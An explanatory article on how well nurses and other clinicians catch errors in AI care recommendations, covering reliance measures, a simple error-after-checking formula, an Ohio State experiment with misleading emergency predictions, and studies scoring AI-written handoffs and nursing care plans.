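# Can nurses and other clinicians usefully check AI care recommendations?

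## What it means to check an AI recommendation

Hospitals and clinics use software that predicts which patients will get worse, suggests doses and diagnoses, and drafts care plans and messages. The software is sometimes wrong, and the organisations that install it rely on nurses, doctors and other clinicians to notice when it is. For example, a program might mark a patient who had a bowel operation two days ago as at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It advises blood cultures and a call to the doctor on duty. The patient's pulse is fast, but her nurse knows that she has just walked back from the bathroom and that her painkiller is an hour late, neither of which is in the program's data. The nurse can accept the advice, change it (painkiller first, then a fresh set of measurements in twenty minutes) or reject it.

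A recommendation is any machine output meant to guide care, such as a risk score, a dose or a drafted message. A nurse checks it by judging whether it is right and then accepting, changing or rejecting it. She overrides it if she decides not to follow it. The evidence on how well clinicians do this comes from experiments on written cases, live use in hospitals and Kenyan clinics, proposals to retrain systems on clinicians' corrections, and rules based on the assumption that clinicians are free to refuse.

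### Four outcomes

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the nurse can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice are both good. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. If the patient on the surgical ward does have sepsis, waiting twenty minutes is under-reliance, and the delay may hurt her. If she does not, taking blood cultures is over-reliance. It uses some of the doctor's time and exposes her to a needle, and perhaps antibiotics, that she did not need. If the nurse changes the recommendation on the point in question, that counts as rejecting it.

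*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that taking the advice is the best option. Asking nurses in a survey whether they trust a tool therefore doesn't establish whether they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, argues for measuring the behaviour directly.

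Over-reliance can happen to a careful nurse who lacks the information that would expose the AI's mistake, whereas automation bias is a tendency in the person. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, define it as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reproduces a fuller definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means the nurse stops looking for information because the system has already provided an answer.

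The idea began in aviation research, which distinguished commission errors, where someone acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applies this distinction to software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. A prescriber may act on a false alert, or may overlook a dangerous dose because no alert appeared. Omission errors don't fit easily into the four outcomes, because there is no recommendation to reject, but they can be included by counting silence as a recommendation to do nothing. That seems fair for a program that watches every patient, but it makes checking a much larger job, because the nurse then has to check the patients the program didn't flag as well as those it did.

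Complacency, a related term, means paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. Newer systems such as large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) may also make automation bias more likely because they write fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly.

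### What the clinician thought first

Counting how often clinicians follow correct AI advice overstates how well they use it, because the count includes cases they would have got right on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is right about 100 patients. A nurse working alone would have been right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. After seeing the AI's advice, she corrects her answer on 5 of those 20. She ends up agreeing with the AI on 85 of the 100 patients, but she stayed wrong in 15 of the 20 cases where its advice could have corrected her.

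Schemmer and colleagues have the clinician answer, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. They set aside cases where the clinician's first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell from those cases whether the clinician relied on the AI or on their own judgment. The remaining cases, where the two disagree, fall into four sequences.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the clinician did |
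|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Took up good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Held on to a mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held on to a good answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a good answer |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. In the invented example, it is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician keeps their first answer, counting only cases where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. Both measures are needed because a clinician who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Neither can be calculated unless the clinician's first answer is known.

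Schemmer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" more narrowly than most writers, applying it only to the last row of the table. The older, wider usage covers every case of following wrong advice, including those where the clinician had made the same mistake before seeing it. Only the wider meaning can be applied when nobody recorded the clinician's first answer, which is usually the case on a working ward.

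Researchers can measure reliance on an AI by having people record their own judgement before they see its recommendation and then make a final decision, but this two-step procedure may also change how much people rely on it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first judgement, and that in many real decisions people make no separate judgement before they see the AI's output. The procedure is still close to standard, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 experiments. They also found that 20 of the 22 recruited novices, mostly lay people or online crowd workers, so the field's general findings should be applied to nurses with care.

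### When checking reduces error

A nurse who rejects some wrong AI recommendations will also reject some correct ones, so her checking helps only if the errors she prevents outweigh the errors she introduces.

- e is the AI's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong.
- d is the chance that the nurse rejects a wrong recommendation.
- c is the chance that what she does in its place is right.
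- f is the chance that she rejects a right recommendation.
- h is the chance that what she does in its place is wrong.

Wrong advice turns into right care with probability dc, so a share e(1 − dc) of all decisions stays wrong. Right advice turns into wrong care with probability fh, which adds (1 − e)fh. Hence

error after checking = e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)fh.

Checking lowers the error rate only if edc is greater than (1 − e)fh.

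Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nurse rejects half of an AI's wrong recommendations (d = 0.5) and 10% of its right ones (f = 0.1). When she rejects a wrong recommendation, she corrects it 80% of the time (c = 0.8). When she rejects a right one, she replaces it with a wrong one 30% of the time (h = 0.3). If the AI has an error rate of 8%, then 80 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. She rejects 40 of these and corrects 32, which leaves 48 errors. She also rejects 92 of the 920 right recommendations and introduces about 28 new errors. The total is about 76 errors, so her checking lowers the error rate from 8% to 7.6%. With an AI that errs 30% of the time, the same nurse lowers the rate to 20.1%. If she instead rejects 20% of right recommendations (f = 0.2), her checking raises the 8% error rate to 10.3%.

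| AI's error rate | Chance of rejecting right advice | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.1 | 7.6% |
| 30% | 0.1 | 20.1% |
| 8% | 0.2 | 10.3% |

The break-even error rate is fh/(fh + dc), which is about 7% for the first nurse and 13% for the more suspicious one. When the AI's error rate is below that, patients would do better, by this measure, if the nurse accepted every recommendation. A good AI is therefore hard to check usefully, because nearly all its advice is right and each needless rejection could harm a patient.

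The two reliance measures can be converted into dc and fh. Suppose a nurse's first answer would be right for half of the patients about whom the AI is wrong, and for 90% of those about whom it is right. If her relative self-reliance is 80% and her relative AI reliance is 70%, she ends up right on 40% of the wrong recommendations and wrong on 3% of the right ones, which are the values of dc and fh above. This ignores the rare case where she agrees with the AI and then changes her mind. With the 8% AI, the nurse alone would make mistakes on 13.2% of patients, the AI alone on 8%, and the two together on 7.6%. Nearly all of the improvement over the nurse alone comes from having the AI rather than from her checking it. With the 30% AI and the same shares, the nurse alone would make mistakes on 22% of patients, the AI alone on 30%, and the two together on 20.1%. A study that compares only "clinician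 with AI" and "clinician without AI" cannot show how much the checking contributes. It also needs to measure the AI alone.

For a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one and vice versa, so c and h are both 1, and checking helps only if correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right 70% of the time and a reviewer accepts 70% of its answers without being able to tell good from bad, accuracy falls to 58% on average. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers cannot beat it, however skilled she is, because she overrides more than 20 answers in 100 and only 10 are wrong. They also show that a reviewer who blindly accepts seven of ten answers from the 70% AI has an 18.3% chance of appearing to improve on it. In clinical decisions, a reviewer who overrides a right answer can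 often still make an acceptable choice, because there may be several, which is why h was only 0.3 in the example.

The formula treats d and f as fixed traits of the nurse, but they probably aren't fixed. Schoeffer and colleagues note that reliance may depend on how good the AI is. The errors that remain after an AI improves may also be the subtle ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, reports that stricter settings left fewer machine errors but made them harder for people to spot. If that holds in medicine, d falls as e falls, and the case for checking a very accurate system is weaker than the worked example suggests. Schemmer and colleagues add that some errors follow a pattern a person can learn, while others are random. When errors are purely random, the best policy is to follow either the nurse or the AI, whichever is better on average.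 The formula also counts every mistake as equally bad, but a missed sepsis is worse than an unneeded blood test. A hospital could reasonably accept somewhat more errors in total if fewer of them were dangerous.

The source of d also matters. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), an analysis of policing, contrasts two kinds of reviewer. One weighs a narrow tool's output against context the tool lacks. The other faces a general-purpose system's whole analysis and can find an error in it only by knowing or working out the right analysis. The nurse with the sepsis warning is like the first reviewer, because she saw the patient walk back from the bathroom. A nurse reading a machine-written summary of a long chart is closer to the second, because she can find the allergy the summary left out only by reading the chart, which the summary was supposed to save her from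 doing.

### Three jobs under one name

"Checking" AI can refer to three different activities. Before a hospital adopts a tool, it may ask nurses to score a batch of outputs for accuracy, completeness or safety. No patient is waiting, the raters may have plenty of time, and managers can use the resulting estimate of e to decide whether to buy the tool or what to fix in it. The formula describes the second activity, checking at the point of care, where the clinician has one patient, little time, and a decision that takes effect. The third is feedback, in which clinicians send ratings, overrides or corrections to the developers so that later output changes. This feedback loop can lower e for patients the nurse will never meet.

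Skill at one kind of checking is weak evidence of skill at another. A nurse who rates an AI-drafted message four out of five in a quiet office has not shown that she would catch a wrong dose in it at the end of a shift. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) observe that research on how clinicians rate AI output has developed largely in parallel with research on how they make decisions with AI help.

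Overrides can mislead developers who use them as feedback. In the invented example, the nurse with the 8% AI overrides 132 of 1,000 recommendations, but only 40 of those were wrong. A developer who treats every override as an AI error would be mistaken about 70% of the time, even though the nurse is a fairly good checker. Developers need the reason for an override, or a second person's review of it, before they can learn from it.

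### How studies decide who was right

Calculating any of these quantities requires a reference standard, the answer a study treats as correct when it scores decisions. This usually comes from a panel of experts or from what later happened to the patient. Experts disagree, and a panel that sees only the written record may miss what the bedside nurse saw. Outcomes can mislead because treatment changes them. If a warning leads to early antibiotics and the patient stays well, a true alarm can look like a false one.

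Many experiments avoid part of this difficulty by using vignettes, which are written or recorded cases whose answers the researchers have settled in advance. Because the clinicians aren't treating live patients, researchers can show everyone the same case, include wrong advice on purpose and ask for a first answer without delaying anyone's care. Chanda and colleagues, for instance, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again.

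To learn how people treat wrong advice, experimenters have to show them a lot of it, which makes the experiments artificial. Schemmer and colleagues asked lay people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was right 86% of the time, but chose the reviews so that half of the advice each person saw was wrong. Final accuracy in such a study doesn't predict accuracy on a ward. The separate rates of rejecting wrong and right advice are more useful for that purpose, because anyone can put them into the formula with a realistic error rate e. But people who see an error in every second case may well become warier than they would be at work.

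### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information, shown with a recommendation, about why the system made it. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model works as a whole, from local ones, which concern a single case. Bedside clinicians mostly need local explanations. A feature-based explanation lists the patient data that most influenced the output, often with a number or coloured bar showing the size and direction of each influence. For example, it might show that a fast pulse raised the predicted risk and a normal temperature lowered it. The equivalent for an image is a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output, and for text it is a set of highlighted words. Other systems show similar past cases or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change in the data that would have altered the output.

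Language models can give a written rationale for a recommendation or cite guidelines and papers. The rationale is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. A citation gives the clinician a source outside the model to check, provided that she has time to open it and that it supports the claim.

An explanation should raise d in the formula by exposing a bad reason, or lower f by making good advice convincing. On the surgical ward, a line showing that the sepsis score rests mainly on the pulse would help the nurse, because she knows about the patient's walk to the bathroom. But Schemmer and colleagues describe how people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and follow the advice more often whether or not it is right, which lowers both f and d. The explanation can also be faulty, as Raees and Papangelis point out, so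 a right recommendation may come with a wrong reason, or a wrong one with a reason that looks sound.

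## Nurses judging emergencies with correct and misleading AI predictions

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge whether patients were heading for an emergency, and compared judgements made with an AI's help to those made without it. They tested the AI's predictions and explanations separately and together, and included cases in which the prediction was badly wrong.

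### Ten patients, four displays

The participants played the part of nurses monitoring patients remotely, and each worked through ten historical intensive-care cases. Every case came with a chart of the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The researchers varied what the AI added to that chart:

- nothing
- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
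- annotations on the chart that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

The recommendation here is the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. The annotations serve as the explanation and are similar to feature-based explanations.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were emergencies and low concern for those who were not. Participants did not have to decide whether to call a doctor or start a treatment.

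The researchers wanted cases with predictions that ranged from very accurate to very misleading. They discuss the results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay for general readers, and Ohio State University describes the experiment in a press release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Neither explains how the researchers chose the ten cases, but the essay reports that the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy without it. This suggests that the misleading predictions were the algorithm's own mistakes, which would make them more realistic than errors an experimenter plants at random.

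### What the percentages measure

According to the essay in AI Frontiers, participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The Ohio State University press release gives slightly different figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

A loss of 120% would be impossible if the researchers were measuring accuracy, since nobody can get more than all of the patients wrong. They measured the change in people's concern as a share of how well people told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Roughly,

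change in performance = (shift in concern towards the right end of the scale) / (gap in concern between emergencies and non-emergencies, without AI).

As an invented example, suppose unaided participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. The table shows what changes of 60% and 110% would mean for an emergency patient.

| What the participant sees | Concern for an emergency patient | Change in performance |
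|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | none |
| A very accurate prediction | 8.8 | 60% better |
| A very misleading prediction | 3.7 | 110% worse |

At a loss of 100%, participants would be only as concerned about this emergency patient as they normally are about a patient who is fine. Above 100%, they would be even less concerned. This is far worse than some extra noise in the ratings, because the patients who most need attention would be seen last.

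A hospital can't work out from the percentages how many emergencies its nurses would miss, because that depends on how concerned a nurse has to be before she acts. In the table, the nurse's concern without AI is 7. If she calls the doctor at 6 or above, she would have called anyway, so the accurate prediction changes nothing, but the misleading one stops her from calling. If she calls only at 8 or above, the accurate prediction prompts a call she would not otherwise have made, and the misleading one makes no difference. So the rejection rates (d and f) in the formula for error after checking can't be calculated from these results.

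The experiment also differs from the usual two-step procedure because its benchmark is the ratings people gave without AI, rather than a first answer to the same case. Relative self-reliance therefore cannot be calculated for individual participants. The group results still suggest that people gave up good answers, because participants without AI handled some of these cases easily.

### Why the losses were larger than the gains

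According to the essay's figures, the loss from a very misleading prediction was about 1.8 times the gain from a very accurate one. One simple explanation, which is not the researchers' own, is that people give the AI's prediction about the same weight whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a participant's final concern rating is halfway between her own view and the AI's, and she would rate an emergency patient 7 without the AI. If the AI correctly puts the chance of an emergency at 95%, comparable to a rating of 9.5, her final rating is 8.25. If it misleadingly puts the chance at 10%, comparable to a rating of 1, her final rating is 4. The misleading prediction moves her rating by 3 points and the correct one by only 1.25, because her own rating was already close to the right answer.

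This would also explain why the participants and the algorithm did not combine their strengths. The participants were good at some cases the algorithm was bad at, so a team that relied on whichever was stronger on each case would have outperformed either alone. To do that, a nurse has to give the AI less weight when it is wrong. Follow-on analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong.

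The researchers go further in AI Frontiers, arguing that the results do not come from a lack of effort or from participants consciously handing the decision to the machine, and that the AI appeared to change how people thought about the patient. This is hard to establish from ratings of concern, which record a participant's final judgment but not how she reached it. A student who thought "the computer probably knows more than I do" and deliberately moved her rating partway toward the AI's prediction would produce the same numbers. That might even be sensible, given what she knew about the tool and her own inexperience.

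The right remedy depends on why people follow misleading predictions. If they defer to the tool on purpose, telling them which kinds of patient it gets wrong could help a lot. If the prediction changes what they notice in the chart, a warning may do little, and the hospital would have to change what appears on the screen or when.

### What the explanations changed

Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data failed to support the prediction, according to Ohio State University. In those cases, participants still followed the red bar, although the conflicting data was on the same screen. Rayo said the effect of the annotations was "roundly overwhelmed by the presence of that indicator".

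This result casts doubt on the idea that explanations help nurses by exposing bad reasons, because the participants had the information they needed to catch the mistake. They may not have compared the annotations with the prediction, or they may have done so and assumed that the algorithm had accounted for something they couldn't see.

Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, improving judgement in some cases and worsening it in others. Highlighting draws nurses' attention to particular data, so if the algorithm has picked the wrong data, they may spend less time on the rest of the chart.

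Showing annotations without the prediction reduces both the harm and the benefit. If it reduces them in the same proportion, a tool that is harmful on average with a prediction is still harmful on average with annotations alone, and a helpful tool is still helpful. The case for showing only annotations would then have to rest on the worst errors being less severe, which a hospital could reasonably care about.

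These findings apply to one style of annotation shown next to one very prominent bar. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) cautiously concludes that explanations did not consistently offset the effects of poor AI performance. A smaller bar, or one that appeared only after the nurse had read the chart, might make the explanation more effective. Experiments on doctors' prescribing have tested other kinds of explanation.

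### Joint activity testing

The experiment used joint activity testing, a method the Ohio State laboratory has developed since 2020. Joint activity is work done by more than one agent, human or machine. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe the method as evaluating how well the human and the machine perform together as the challenge increases.

The testers assemble cases of increasing difficulty, have people work on them with the technology and usually also without it, and plot performance against difficulty. Ohio State University's licensing page, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, calls these charts joint performance graphs and uses "brittleness" for a collapse in performance when cases become hard. Two tools can have the same average performance even if one gets gradually worse as cases get harder and the other works well until it suddenly fails. A hospital would probably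 prefer the first, because staff have some chance to notice that things are going wrong.

In the nursing experiment, the difficulty that matters most is how misleading the AI's prediction is. From the results, Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical settings:

1. Measure the performance of people and AI together.
2. Examine a range of challenging cases in which the AI's own performance is strong, mediocre and poor.

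Testing people and AI separately would have given the wrong answer here, which is the argument for measuring them together. Neither the participants nor the algorithm was better in every case, and a buyer who saw only the separate results could easily have expected each to catch the other's errors. But on the cases with the most misleading predictions, participants did much worse with the AI than alone.

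The requirement to include cases where the AI does badly exists because averages can hide the harm in those cases. Suppose very accurate predictions typically improve nurses' judgement by 60% and very misleading ones typically worsen it by 108%, the midpoints of the essay's two ranges. If a tool were very accurate for nine patients in ten and very misleading for the tenth, the average change would be 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108, or a gain of about 43%. On this crude calculation, the tool would still improve judgement on average until about 36% of its predictions were very misleading. An evaluation that reported only the average would make the tool look good, even though it would make an emergency look routine or a routine case look like an emergency for one patient in ten.

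The average still matters, though, so the two requirements seem incomplete. A test built around difficult cases shows what happens when the AI fails, but not how often it will fail on a particular ward. A hospital needs to know both to decide whether to use the tool. If very misleading predictions are rare enough, using it could still be right, especially if nurses miss many emergencies without it. The hospital would have to measure how often such predictions occur among its own patients, for instance by running the algorithm for some months without showing nurses its predictions, then comparing those predictions with what happened.

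The researchers acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and that it takes considerable planning and expertise. They are building software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier. The claim that the method lets testers extrapolate to situations they did not test is more doubtful. Morey and Rayo designed the method for this purpose, and Ohio State University advertises it as a benefit to companies that might license the method, but the claim wasn't tested in the nursing experiment. Testing it would require predicting performance on new cases and then running them.

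The essay also warns about patching, which means fixing each failure as a test reveals it. No test finds every failure, and a fix can introduce new ones. The essay favors designing machines so that people can notice and recover from failures nobody anticipated. The first item on the laboratory's preliminary list of design principles is that a machine should show people how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has no internal signal that anything is wrong. This is demanding, since highlighting data that did not fit the prediction wasn't enough in the nursing experiment.

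### How far the results apply to working nurses

About 97% of the participants were students. Most were undergraduates with varying clinical training, and their enrolment was linked to a course activity. The researchers write "nurses" throughout the paper, but the results are mainly evidence about nursing students.

Neither the essay nor the press release reports the 12 licensed nurses' results separately, so they don't establish whether those nurses responded as the students did. According to the press release, the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but a statistical adjustment doesn't compare the two groups. Twelve nurses would also be too few for a useful comparison. They would have made 120 ratings in all, or about three for each case in each version of the display if the researchers spread them evenly.

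Experience might not have protected them. The researchers write that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with practising physicians and advanced practice practitioners, a group that includes nurse practitioners. Their treatment decisions were right 62% of the time when they worked alone and 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions. The task and measure differ from those in the Ohio State study, so the sizes of the drops can't be compared, but performance fell in both.

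The same experiment tested whether withholding inaccurate predictions would help. Accuracy recovered only to 55%, and clinicians became more likely to undertreat patients who needed intervention. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance. In an exploratory analysis, this increase in missed treatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI in practice. So familiarity with AI may help with some kinds of mistake, though not reliably.

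The small number of cases is probably a more serious limit than the small number of licensed nurses. Rayo argues that the team can be highly confident in the findings because the study had 462 participants, when most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30. With that many participants, the study can estimate precisely how people like these respond to these ten patients. It is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to other patients, because the sample size for that question is closer to ten than to 462. The results for the most misleading predictions must depend on a few of the ten cases at most, so one unusual patient could change them a lot. I trust the direction of the effect much more than the exact percentages.

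Working only from a screen is realistic for a remote-monitoring nurse but not for a ward nurse, who can look at the patient's colour, ask how the patient feels and repeat a measurement that seems odd. These checks provide evidence the algorithm doesn't have, which should make a misleading prediction easier to reject. But a ward nurse also has several patients, frequent alarms and perhaps months of seeing the tool be right, and may never go to the bedside of a patient it has marked as low risk. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Studies in working hospitals, such as the CONCERN warning system study described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, can follow real patients' outcomes, but researchers could not ethically show staff misleading warnings on purpose.

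The participants also had no colleagues to consult. On a ward, a worried nurse can ask a more experienced nurse to look at the patient, or call a doctor, who will form their own view. This should catch some mistakes if the second person examines the patient before seeing the prediction. Otherwise, the second opinion is much less useful. And if the nurse already believes the patient is fine because of the prediction, she has no reason to ask anyone.

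## Nurses and doctors reviewing AI-written care plans, handoffs and messages

The Ohio State participants had to decide whether to trust one number. A drafted care plan or handoff summary can contain dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong, and the worst mistake may be an omission. Clinicians check these drafts either by scoring them in a study or by editing them at work before they go to a colleague or a patient.

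### Nurses scoring handoff summaries

*Pediatric Nurses’ Perceptions of the Quality and Usefulness of Clinical Summaries* (2025) compares AI-generated and physician-written summaries for 117 children on the surgery service of a large paediatric hospital system. Three clinical nurses scored both versions with the PDQI-9, a validated questionnaire for judging physicians' notes. Its nine items cover whether a note is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. The nurses first met to agree on what the items meant, then scored the summaries independently.

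The raters ranked the AI's summaries significantly higher overall, and higher on seven of the nine items. The physicians' summaries scored higher on accuracy, averaging 4.80 out of 5 against the AI's 4.06, and on being up to date, at 4.56 against 4.06. The AI's biggest advantage was in comprehensibility, where it averaged 4.60 against 3.61. Across all nine items, the AI's averages add up to 37.8 points out of 45 and the physicians' to 35.8, so the AI's total is 2 points higher even though it scored 1.2 points lower on accuracy and being up to date combined. A nurse taking over a child from the operating theatre might well consider those 1.2 points more important than all of the extra readability.

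*Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports how two nurse leaders from Children's Health, a hospital system in Dallas, explained the test's results at a conference. They said the AI replaces abbreviations and acronyms with plain English, which takes longer to read. The physician's version is precise, but only some clinicians understand it. Some of the AI's wording makes a nurse stop and wonder whether the surgeon meant it.

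This last problem may come from the same rewriting that makes the summaries easier to read. For example, "MS" in a drug order can stand for morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. A nurse who isn't sure which is meant can ask. If the AI has expanded the abbreviation to the wrong drug, the sentence is clearer and the nurse has less reason to ask.

Neither the study's abstract nor Hagland's report lists the errors behind the lower accuracy scores or states whether the nurses checked the summaries against the chart. The nurses could probably tell which version the AI had written, because the styles were so different. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which participants correctly identified AI-written messages 73% of the time. Nurses who recognize the AI's version could let their opinion of the new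 tool affect their scores.

The AI's overall advantage doesn't hold in every study. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,600 patient records to study notes written when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. The AI's notes scored lower than the physicians' on usefulness (4.04 against 4.36 out of 5) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50), although the evaluation found no critical safety risks.

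### Why a clear text can be wrong

A reader can judge whether a text is clear, organised and succinct just by reading it, but checking its accuracy means comparing it with the patient's record, and ultimately with the patient.

Suppose a summary of the patient who had the bowel operation reads: "She is drinking clear fluids, her pain is controlled and she has no known allergies." That was true yesterday, but this morning her abdomen was swollen and the surgeon stopped all fluids by mouth. A rater who has only the summary would give it 5 for clarity and have no reason to mark it down for accuracy. Reading yesterday's note as well would make the rater more confident in the summary, even though it is out of date.

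A rater who reads only the summary can check that it covers the usual topics, such as pain, fluids and allergies, but can't tell whether it leaves out an unusual fact about the patient. The review *For the record*, which covers software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving raters the source. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, two paediatric cardiologists reviewed each AI summary alongside the original progress note. They scored its accuracy, what it omitted and whether it needed revision. This lets a rater catch a summary that contradicts the note, but it doesn't help if the note was wrong or the patient's condition has changed since a doctor wrote it.

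### What a score can tell a developer

If two nurses often disagree about the same text, at least one of them is often wrong about it. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. In the Dallas study, a version of kappa for several raters showed "fair" agreement (0.21 to 0.40, by the usual convention) on five items and only "slight" agreement (0.20 or less) on the other four.

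As an invented example, suppose two nurses each read the same 100 summaries and mark those that contain a serious error.

| | Nurse B marks an error | Nurse B marks none |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A marks an error | 3 | 7 |
| Nurse A marks none | 7 | 83 |

The nurses agree on 86 of the 100 summaries, but because each marks only 10%, they would agree on about 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, which is at the low end of "fair".

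Both nurses report an error rate of 10%, but the matching figures don't confirm that rate, because 14 summaries were marked by only one of the nurses. If all 14 contain real errors, the true rate is at least 17% and each nurse missed at least seven. If all 14 are false alarms, the rate could be as low as 3%. A developer also doesn't know which summaries to fix until someone compares the 14 with the patients' charts. Anyone who wants to train a system on such ratings has the same problem.

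Low agreement is less of a problem when comparing how good two systems are on average. Random disagreements partly cancel out over 117 patients, so the Dallas nurses could still find a significant difference between the AI and the physicians. The developer can learn from this that the AI's summaries need to be more accurate, but not which statements are wrong.

Averaging can also hide an error that one rater found. If two nurses rate a summary 5 and a third rates it 2 because she noticed a wrong dose, the mean is 4, the same as if all three had rated it 4.

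### Care plans with nearly perfect scores

A nursing care plan sets out a patient's problems, the goals of care and what the nurses should do. Researchers have tended to write their own rubrics for scoring AI-written plans. In *Development and validation of the Nursing Process Evaluation Tool (NPET)*, Abudari, Abu-abbas and colleagues (2025) say they built one for AI-generated nursing documentation because no validated instrument existed.

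*Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested AI-written care plans for women who had recently given birth. The researchers summarised 120 real cases from a hospital in Xi'an in a standard format and had two language models, ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3, each write a plan for every case. Three experts in obstetric care or midwifery nursing, each with more than 15 years' experience, scored the 240 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The rubric covered clinical appropriateness, individualisation, comprehensiveness, actionability, safety, triage (when to involve a doctor), and structure and clarity.

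ChatGPT's plans scored 5.00 for both safety and triage in all 120 cases, while DeepSeek's averaged 3.61 for safety and 3.27 for triage. Each score was the median of three experts' ratings, so a plan scored 5 whenever at least two experts gave it full marks, even if the third found a problem. For example, a plan that one expert rated 2 for failing to warn about heavy bleeding would still score 5 if the other two rated it 5.

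Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. For the care plans, it was between 0.71 and 0.90 for the average of the three experts, but between 0.45 and 0.75 for a single expert. Averaging improves reliability in a predictable way. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of three raters has a reliability of

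3r / (1 + 2r).

The lowest value for one expert, r = 0.446, gives about 0.71 for the panel. Researchers can reasonably emphasise the higher figure because they rely on the panel. On a ward, one nurse usually checks each plan, so the lower figure is more relevant.

Even the single-expert figures probably overstate how well the experts agreed. The calculation combined both models' plans, and about 80% of the variation in the final safety scores comes from the gap between the two models (a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations). The experts may therefore have agreed mainly on which model wrote safer plans. A nurse's job is closer to picking out the unsafe plans among those written by one model, and it is much less certain that the experts would have picked the same ones.

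In a separate part of the study, the experts scored the models' answers to questions based on guidelines. The panel's reliability was only 0.44 for correctness and 0.41 for safety, the two qualities that matter most to a patient. Zhao and colleagues class both values as poor. By the formula above, 0.41 for the panel corresponds to about 0.19 for one expert. Reliability may be low partly because most of the answers got about the same mark for correctness, which leaves few real differences to agree about.

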